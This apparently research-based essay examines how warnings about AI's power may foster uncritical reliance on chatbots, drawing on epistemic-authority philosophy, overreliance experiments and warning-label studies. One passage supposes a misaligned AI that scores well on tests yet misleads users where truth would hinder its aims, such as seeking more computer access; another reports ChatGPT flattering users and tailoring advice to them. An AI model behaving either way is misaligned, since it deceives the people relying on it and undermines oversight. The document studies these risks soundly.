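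A better AI can also make people so careless that they lose the benefit of using it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. The recruiters with the better AI presumably stopped using knowledge about hiring that the AI lacked.

### Letting an authority decide

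Philosophers have a similar argument about human experts. They call someone an *epistemic authority* for you on a subject if that person is much better placed than you to know about it. In a 2012 book, Linda Zagzebski argued that when you learn what such an authority believes, their belief should be a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" the same thing, rather than one you weigh together with your own evidence. This view is called *preemptionism*.

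*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) traces the main argument for deferring to an authority to the philosopher Joseph Raz. If the authority is right more often than you are, following it every time gives you its success rate. Whenever you depart from it for your own reasons, you risk falling back towards your own lower rate. A small example is the user who gets 84 by checking instead of 85 by accepting everything.

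Zagzebski does allow for withdrawing trust. If a doctor who has always given sensible advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority.

One objection is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that a flight should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. The instructor called this nonsense and told Bocheński to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, but couldn't know whether the instructor had considered the calculations. Someone with a kidney condition who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen may be in a stronger position, because they can know that they never mentioned the condition.

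Defenders of preemptionism reply that when a layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's, the matter falls outside the authority's domain. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight but you see none in a clear sky, you may trust what you see. Jäger finds this reply odd because it implies that the astronomer also loses authority if you do see the comet.

Katherine Dormandy objects that your own reasons still count when you agree with the authority. The example in which the user gets 60 of 100 questions right and the AI gets 85 shows how much those reasons can matter. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 51 questions and both are wrong on 6, so when they agree, the answer is right 89% of the time. They disagree on the other 43, and the AI is right on 34 of those, or 79%.

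The user should therefore go with the AI either way, as Zagzebski would advise. But they should still consider their own opinion, because it helps them judge how confident to be. A 21% chance that the answer is wrong may justify calling the pharmacist when an 11% chance does not.

That signal depends on the two opinions being independent. If the user's view of ibuprofen comes from the same websites the AI learned from, their agreement means much less. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that people who misjudge this overlap can make worse decisions with AI advice than without it.

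Jennifer Lackey objects that people can choose the wrong authorities. Someone brought up among white supremacists will sincerely judge that the group's leaders are the best guides to the truth, and under preemptionism, they should then give up any reasons for doubt. Jäger answers that such leaders are not authorities, because an authority must actually be better placed to know, but he concedes that this doesn't help people who have mistaken someone for an authority.

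Lackey's problem resembles the worry about risk advocacy, because a warning can convince people that AI is an authority even if it isn't one. Authority is also limited to particular subjects, which matters here because AI's abilities are so uneven.

Many critics accept the moderate position that it is sometimes right to replace your own reasons with an authority's judgment, for example when you are clueless about a subject and know that the authority is highly reliable. People often ask chatbots about subjects they are clueless about, but they don't know how reliable the chatbot is.

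### Whether AI can be an authority

Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be "artificial epistemic authorities". Lange (2025) agrees in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, provided that authority depends on being reliable and better placed to know, rather than on having beliefs or intending to communicate them. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high accuracy gives AI genuine expertise or obliges people to rely on it.

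The disagreement may matter less to users than to philosophers. Jäger distinguishes authorities from experts, using the example of a grandmother who can tell a child how fish breathe but is not an ichthyologist. If an AI can likewise answer a person's question about a headache, it hardly matters to that person whether the AI has expertise in a deeper sense. It matters more to someone who wants to understand the subject, because a pupil who only copies an answer has not learned why it is right.

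Lange thinks the objections to preemptionism become stronger when the authority is a machine. An AI system's record of success can make it look infallible, and it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. (Chatbots do express doubt in words, which is useful only if they do so when they are likely to be wrong.) Lange therefore proposes that people should defer to an authoritative AI by default, but reconsider in four situations, all of which could arise with the ibuprofen question:

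- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system, as it might with a rarely prescribed heart drug.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors, such as references that turn out not to exist.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees, for example the leaflet.
- The user has a reason that the AI has plausibly not considered, such as the kidney condition.

Lange presents this as an alternative to preemptionism, but it would often lead to the same behaviour. A vague feeling that the answer is wrong meets none of the four conditions, so the user in the 60/85 example should accept the AI's answer unless they have a stronger reason to doubt it.

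The first condition is hard to apply to chatbots. Lange writes that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, and that medical imaging tools with a narrow purpose and rigorous clinical testing come closest. A general chatbot answers questions on almost any topic, and nobody has validated it on most of them. But an unvalidated source may still be the best one available if, for example, the pharmacy is closed and the alternative is a guess, though waiting until morning may be better than either.

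### Where a good average is not enough

The track-record argument depends on a system continuing to answer as it did while building that record. A *misaligned* system, one with aims its developers did not intend, might not. It could answer 999 of 1,000 test questions correctly, mislead people on the one where a true answer would hinder its aims, and still have an excellent average score.

Jäger's fullest definition of authority accounts for this problem by requiring an authority to be both able and prepared to help. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower form of Zagzebski's thesis with a human version of the problem in mind, in which authorities prey on people who trust them. The danger seems remote for a question about ibuprofen, but it is more serious for questions in which a system might have a stake, such as whether a company should give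 its AI agents more access to its computers. In such cases, thinking highly of AI's ability is no reason to believe its answer, because a more able system would also be better at misleading people.

Flattery is a more ordinary problem. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, and some with another participant. People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. ChatGPT endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone.

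When the researchers asked the model directly what it would do with the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. Its advice evidently depended on who it was talking to. People also rated advisers who agreed with them, human or AI, as less manipulative.

The flattery did no measurable harm in this experiment. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences could easily be due to chance. There was also no right answer about how much to donate. But if a chatbot shifts towards what its user already thinks about a medical question, testing it without showing it the user's opinion will overstate its accuracy in use. Its agreement would also no longer be evidence, so the 89% in the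 earlier calculation would be too high.

The remaining problem appears only when many people rely on the same system. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead repeat the answer of one AI that is right 85% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 85%.

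Real people's mistakes are never fully independent, so the true loss would be smaller. Still, variety appears to help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models beat either alone, because they made different errors that cancelled out. The benefit shrinks when people and AI fail on the same cases, which may be why Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers caught fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people and machines may share errors because they draw on the same literature.

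Losing this variety matters for a panel of doctors or an electorate, which pools its members' opinions, but less for someone with a headache who wants the best single answer. For drug advice, the bigger concern is that one mistake in a popular chatbot could reach many patients at once, while a pharmacist's mistake reaches only their own customers. But once someone notices the chatbot's mistake, its developer can correct it for everybody.

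### People who rely too little

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name *algorithm aversion* to people's tendency to abandon a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people who had seen a model's forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

People's aversion to AI seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly negatively to AI (d = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation), and more negatively to robots and to AI in transport or public safety. Responses have become less negative over time, particularly judgements of AI's competence, and the aversion was close to zero in the most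 recent years. It was also weaker in more realistic studies. These results don't show whether people were right to respond as they did, so an average of zero could still include many people who reject good advice and many who accept bad advice.

Doctors may still rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who often dismiss accurate suggestions and keep their first impression, and reports some critics' view that a human reviewer then adds only noise. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes a reason why AI has helped doctors with some tasks and not others. When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the doctor can easily check it by looking at the spot. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so doctors who could not have reached it themselves may not recognise that it is right. No trial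 has tested this explanation, but it fits the rule that checking helps only people who can tell good answers from bad.

AI can now be much more accurate than doctors at diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which works through a case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its opinion. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

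By the rule above, a doctor reviewing the system's answers to the difficult cases would have to be about five times as likely to overturn a wrong diagnosis as a right one just to break even. Even that wouldn't be enough in practice because, unlike with a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't supply the right one. Few generalists who solve 36% of such cases could do this well, so most of them would do better to accept the system's answer on cases like these.

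This result is limited because the cases were simulated, the physicians worked alone rather than in specialist teams, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the tool on patients in emergency waiting rooms in Boston. The score also doesn't apply to the chatbot on someone's phone, which can't order a blood test and may never ask about their kidneys.

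### Whether advocates should play down what AI can do

Results like Microsoft's pose a dilemma for people who warn about AI. The results are true and show how fast the technology is advancing, but a reader might take them as a reason to accept any chatbot's medical advice. The title of Microsoft's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), does not discourage that reading. People who warn about AI could protect such readers by understating what it can do.

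The most obvious objection to understating what AI can do is that it would deceive people, even if for their own good. The deception would also affect decisions other than the one that prompted it. Readers who come to believe that AI is poor at medicine will check its answers about ibuprofen more carefully, but they may also ignore a correct suggestion that their headache needs urgent attention, or oppose a tool that would help their hospital find cancers. They are also likely to discover the deception, since anyone can try a chatbot, and they would then be less likely to believe an advocate who had misled them when that advocate warns about AI's dangers.

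Legislators also need candid information about what AI can do. To decide whether an AI system may diagnose patients without a doctor, they need to know that it scored 83% and how the test worked. Candour matters even more for catastrophic risk, because the argument that AI might escape human control depends on AI being very capable, and advocates who play down its capabilities lose much of the reason for their warning.

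One argument for restraint is that true statements can mislead. A pharmacist who tells a customer that a drug has had spectacular results, knowing it treats a disease the customer doesn't have, can't excuse the misunderstanding by saying that every word was accurate. If advocates can foresee that readers will draw a false conclusion about their own chatbot, they bear some responsibility for it. Advocates also choose which facts to include, and leaving out a diagnostic score that has no bearing on the argument is not a lie. Nobody expects an article about losing control of AI to list everything AI can do.

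How much this matters depends partly on how much harm true claims about AI's power do. Rough calculations from the population quiz suggested that a fairly persuasive message might lead people to accept about one percentage point more wrong answers, if it has any effect at all, and probably more right answers too. In the 60/85 example, a user who switched to the AI's answer one percentage point more often when the two disagreed would gain one right answer in every 400 questions. If the AI were right only half the time, they would lose one in every 1,000. We can't infer much from these small averages about rare, dangerous mistakes, and a single wrong answer about a heart drug could outweigh hundreds of trivial right ones. But such small average effects are a weak reason to misinform the public about a technology it has to decide how to govern.

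Honesty therefore seems more important than protecting users when the two conflict, though they conflict less often than the dilemma suggests. Advocates have the most reason to hold back a claim when it is impressive, concerns something people use chatbots for, and comes from a different system or from conditions those people can't reproduce. Microsoft's 83% figure meets all three conditions. An advocate who needs the figure can make it less misleading by adding that the system could order tests and that the patients were simulated, which also tells readers more about AI.

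## How to warn about powerful AI without encouraging uncritical use

Adding context to a figure such as Microsoft's 83% protects readers only if it changes what they do with a chatbot's answers. No one appears to have tested whether it does so in warnings about catastrophe. Researchers have tested warnings about chatbots' everyday faults, and most of these warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot more clearly than their use of it.

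### Warnings about everyday faults

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, came closest to the ibuprofen question. They showed 500 Americans five conversations in which someone asks a chatbot about a health matter such as diabetes, arthritis or loneliness. A control group saw only the usual chatbot disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes". Everyone else first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models, giving an example of a bad answer and explaining what was wrong with it.

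People who read the cards trusted AI less for health information than the control group did (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale). Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, though both kinds used health examples. The cards also made people less comfortable with AI, compared with a web search, for medical questions but not for companionship.

But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI (3.85 against 3.97). Many wrote that they would be more careful, but few said what they would check or how. The lack of added confidence may not be a bad result, because in the control group the people who knew least about AI were the most confident in their decisions, and some of them had good reason to be less confident. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone accepted fewer wrong answers, so the lower trust could reflect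 either better judgement or general suspicion.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both a chatbot's influence and people's opinion of it. In the experiment, 2,610 participants each told a chatbot about a real conflict with someone in their life. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and others saw a banner above the whole conversation. The simplest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

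The simplest label made no detectable difference. The two labels about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. But those two labels did not clearly make people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends.

Flattery labels on a chatbot may have a small effect on people's judgement, although Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that they change how people see a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence. In their study, the labels lowered people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. The researchers had planned to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an effect of 0.15, and the data don't rule that out for this belief. The labels may have done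 so little because they did not change how understood and validated people felt.

A label on every conversation cannot show which answer is wrong. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tried marking individual answers instead. They built a browser extension in which a second AI reviewed each reply from ChatGPT or Claude and flagged problems such as overconfidence or possibly made-up information. Forty-five frequent chatbot users had the extension for two weeks, with the flags hidden in the first week and visible in the second. The second AI flagged about 44% of replies.

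Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their average trust in chatbots hardly changed (from 3.27 to 3.20 on a five-point scale). Users asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot in their next message 10.8% of the time when they could see a flag and 8.7% of the time when the flags were hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. The chat logs don't show whether anyone looked at a leaflet or another website. In the survey, users reported less checking of every kind while the flags were visible, but only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was statistically significant.

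The flags may have reassured people about unflagged answers. One user felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and another wrote about the time after the study, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." This is risky because the reviewing AI makes mistakes too. In a test on 100 conversations, it disagreed with the researchers on a quarter of them about whether there was any problem. Similarly, if an advocate's caveat mentions only medicine, some readers may conclude that chatbots are safe for questions about tax.

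### Lessons and reminders

Teaching people about AI before they use it has had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong. Roughly half of the students first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, how it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a short introduction to ChatGPT.

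Students who had the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few people. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1%, and that difference was statistically significant. On average, the lesson led each student to accept about 0.3 fewer wrong solutions and reject 0.7 more right ones.

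Even when students rejected a wrong solution, they seldom found the right answer. Across both groups, they rejected a wrong solution 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The students had no better source to consult, like someone who doubts a chatbot's advice on ibuprofen but no longer has the leaflet.

Simply urging people to be sceptical of AI may do more harm than good. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

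Some lessons have worked. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop with practice improved pupils' answers in a science task and their judgement of which answers were correct. Practice may matter a lot, but an advocate can't provide it in a three-minute television appearance.

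*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for a short message. The researchers had 400 people answer two hard reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from a language model. Some saw plain advice. For others, the researchers added a reminder, highlighted the model's least certain words, or showed the model's argument for an answer without the answer itself. The reminder began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

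The table shows what people did on the reasoning questions when the advice differed from their own first answer.

| Form of the advice | Switched when the advice was right | Stood firm when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

With plain advice, people switched to right answers only 10 percentage points more often than to wrong ones (66% vs. 56%). With the reminder, the gap was 27 points (71% vs. 44%). The other two versions mostly made people follow both good and bad advice less often.

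It would be surprising if a one-sentence reminder made people's reliance more appropriate, because the same reminder appeared under every answer and gave no clue to which ones were wrong. Bo and colleagues compared the three versions with plain advice on four measures of appropriate reliance, one for the reasoning questions and three for the jars. Of these 12 comparisons, only the reminder's effect on the reasoning questions was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and that may be luck. The reminder did not clearly help with the jars, perhaps because nobody can look up the number of jellybeans in a photograph.

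### What a warning should include

These experiments and those described earlier suggest four principles for warning about AI's power. None of the evidence comes from warnings about catastrophe, so even the principles that researchers have tested may work differently in such warnings.

| Principle | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| Name a task, and how often or where AI gets it wrong | Tested alongside AI advice, with promising results |
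| Separate what AI can do from how often it is right and whether it is aligned | Only inferred |
| Explain why errors arise | Tested, with mixed results |
| Tell readers what they can check, and against what | Partly tested |

The evidence for naming a specific task in a warning comes mainly from comparing specific warnings with general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle information that chatbots invent. It found that general warnings, which are among the easiest for organisations to add, had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not. But Cabrera and colleagues found in an experiment that describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch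 its errors in three kinds of task.

An error rate would be even more useful, but advocates seldom have a reliable one because a chatbot's accuracy varies widely with the version and the question. An error rate can also backfire. In the speed-dating experiment, people followed a model more when they read that it was 90% accurate, so "wrong one time in ten" may reassure readers who had expected worse. Without a figure for the same system and kind of question, it is better to describe a weakness.

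Warnings about powerful AI should separate three kinds of claim. "AI can find flaws in software that experts missed" is about capability, "this chatbot gets one in 20 dosage questions wrong" is about reliability, and "nobody can be sure that a more powerful system would do what its makers intend" is about alignment. Readers who hear only about capability and alignment have to guess how reliable the AI is, and may well base that guess on its capability. Telling them outright that capability doesn't establish reliability should reduce the guesswork, but no one appears to have tested this.

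Explaining why AI makes errors has had little effect in experiments. Half of the people who read the card in Zhou and colleagues' experiment also learned how language models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities. This had no clear effect on their trust or on their confidence in deciding when to use AI. Puppart and Aru's lesson taught similar material. The best result came from the "machine" video, whose viewers accepted fewer self-contradictory answers. An explanation is probably most useful when it suggests something to do. Telling someone with a headache that AI predicts the next word doesn't help them decide whether to take ibuprofen, but telling them that it has only the details they provide might prompt them to mention their kidney problems.

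A warning should tell readers what to check, because "verify important information" leaves them to work that out. Blanchard and colleagues found that citing sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The source also has to be independent of the chatbot. *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?* (Cleaveland and Newman, 2023) describes a lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer had tried to verify them by asking ChatGPT, which said they were real. A warning should therefore name a check that doesn't involve the chatbot, such as the leaflet or a pharmacist for a question about medicine.

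### Rewriting a warning

Here is an invented warning that speaks only of superhuman power:

> AI has solved problems that the world's best mathematicians couldn't, and it can break into networks that experts thought were secure. Soon it will outthink all of us at everything, and nobody will be able to stop it.

And here is a version that follows the four principles:

> Some AI systems have solved mathematics problems that had defeated experts for decades, and some can break into well-defended computer networks. Companies are trying to build far more capable systems, and nobody knows how to make sure those systems will do what people want. If they don't, we may be unable to stop them. You can ask your representative to require independent safety tests before anyone releases such systems. The chatbot on your phone can still be wrong about your medicines. It may not have information about the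 other tablets you take, and its wrong answers sound just like its right ones. It's safer to read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist before you take anything on its advice.

The new version keeps both feats because advocates shouldn't understate what AI can do. But it attributes them to "some AI systems" instead of "AI", so that readers are less likely to credit their own chatbot with the work of a model they can't use.

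The warning no longer includes the phrase "at everything", because "far more capable" is enough. The feats don't support a forecast that broad, and it encouraged the inference that the argument's second premise needs. A reader who believes that AI will soon outthink everyone at everything also has reason to expect good advice from it about ibuprofen.

In the original, loss of control results from power alone. The new version adds that nobody knows how to make such systems do what people want, which is a claim about alignment. It also changes "nobody will be able to stop it" from a certainty to a possibility that readers could help prevent.

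The second paragraph mentions medicines because a wrong answer about them can do serious harm. It gives no error rate because the writer can't know which chatbot the reader uses or what they will ask. It gives only two of the many reasons for errors, both of which readers can act on. They can supply information the chatbot may be missing, and once they know that wrong answers sound convincing, they can stop treating a confident tone as a good sign. The last sentence names two checks that don't depend on the chatbot.

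The new version is about three times as long as the original. If there isn't room for it, one sentence could convey most of the second paragraph: "An AI that can hack a bank can still be wrong about your medicine, so read the leaflet."

### What the additions might cost

Advocates want people to act, and a message made longer by a paragraph about leaflets may move fewer of them. No one appears to have tested this by comparing warnings with and without such additions. The nearest evidence, from *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compares messages on different themes. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

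Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and worst or second worst in most demographic groups. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. It acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

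If concrete, personal messages are more compelling, a sentence about the reader's own medicine might strengthen a warning. This inference is weak, though, because the survey measured which messages people preferred, not whether they went on to sign anything, and a theme that doesn't appeal to most people could still persuade a committed few.

Warning about jobs instead could also make overreliance worse. Warnings about extinction are mostly about hacking, strategy and systems that don't exist yet. A warning that AI will replace nurses and accountants implies that it is already good enough, or nearly so, to do the work of people readers might otherwise ask for advice. Jobs, the theme that appealed most in the survey, may therefore also be the theme most likely to convince readers that a chatbot can replace a pharmacist. Messages about children probably have the opposite effect when they describe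 chatbots giving harmful advice. No one appears to have tested either possibility.

Research on frightening messages gives advocates a reason to tell people what they can do about the threat. Zhou and colleagues summarise a model by Kim Witte in which people judge how serious a threat is and, separately, whether they can do anything about it. Those who feel threatened but helpless tend to avoid the subject. A meta-analysis of 127 papers found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they also helped people understand how to respond.

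A warning about powerful AI needs two such responses because catastrophe and wrong chatbot answers are separate problems. Readers can sign a petition to help prevent the first and read a leaflet to guard against the second. But the advice about leaflets could make the call for regulation seem like a consumer tip too. Similarly, in the focus groups behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people who worried about losing their job to AI often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the problem with politics. The rewritten warning therefore puts the political request first and the advice about leaflets in a separate paragraph.

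Readers might also conclude that an AI that can't be trusted about ibuprofen is too weak to threaten anyone. A warning can avoid suggesting that the AI is stupid by attributing its mistakes to missing information, as in "it may not know what other tablets you take", rather than saying "it makes silly errors". Even a brilliant doctor could make the same mistake without seeing the patient's notes.

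Advocates who exaggerate chatbots' faults would also lose credibility. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' experiment objected that the AI in the examples "gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". Readers who have had many good answers from chatbots may react the same way to an advocate's exaggerations.

A rough calculation with invented figures can help an advocate weigh the signatures lost because of the additions against the wrong answers readers no longer accept. Suppose a message reaches 100,000 people, 2% of whom would sign a petition, and the additions put off one in ten of those signers, so the campaign loses 200 signatures. Suppose also that each reader gets 10 wrong answers a year from chatbots, and that the additions lower the share they accept by one percentage point. Readers would then accept 10,000 fewer wrong answers if the effect lasts a year, but only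 about 190 fewer, most of them probably trivial, if it lasts a week.

How long the effect lasts therefore matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, and the experiments on warnings measured it poorly or not at all. A week seems more realistic than a year for something people read once. If the effect does last about a week, the additions are worth including where there is easily room for them, as in a long article or interview, or where the warning itself mentions medicine, law or money, but they don't belong on every placard.

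### Advocates, journalists and AI companies

Readers may have forgotten a caveat by the time they ask a chatbot for advice. Advocates may therefore help most by not creating a false impression in the first place. They can name the system behind a feat and avoid promising that AI will be better than people at everything. These changes add few words and don't require readers to remember a separate warning.

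Journalists decide how much of this reaches the public, because most people hear warnings only second-hand. A reporter covering OpenAI's mathematics results can say how many problems the model attempted and mention that the public could not use it. Headlines matter most because many people read nothing else, and they could often name the particular system instead of saying "AI". This advice is inferred from how people generalise, because there seems to be no research on how reporting on AI risk affects the way readers use chatbots.

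AI companies have the best opportunity to discourage uncritical use, because their products are on the screen when someone decides whether to accept an answer. They have not always used it well. Cleaveland and Newman point out that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a 60-page document on the model's risks, while ChatGPT's opening screen listed just three limitations, including that it might "occasionally" produce incorrect information. Companies also know more than any advocate about how often their models are wrong on each kind of task, and could publish those error rates.

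The evidence on labels suggests that adding another disclaimer would achieve little. Lawmakers in California and New York have considered requiring labels on companion chatbots, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. A disclaimer may not protect companies much either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case Blanchard and colleagues describe, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

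Companies could do more by changing the answers themselves. Links to sources make checking easier, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could ask users questions before validating their views. A chatbot answering a medical question could likewise ask which blood-pressure tablets the patient takes and whether they have kidney problems. This would prevent some errors that no warning could help the user notice.

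Companies sometimes have a commercial incentive not to add warnings. The flattery labels slightly reduced people's desire to use the chatbot again, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, so a company that depends on repeat use has little reason to add them voluntarily. Regulators could require companies to show that a safeguard such as a banner does more than lower trust, and that it leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.
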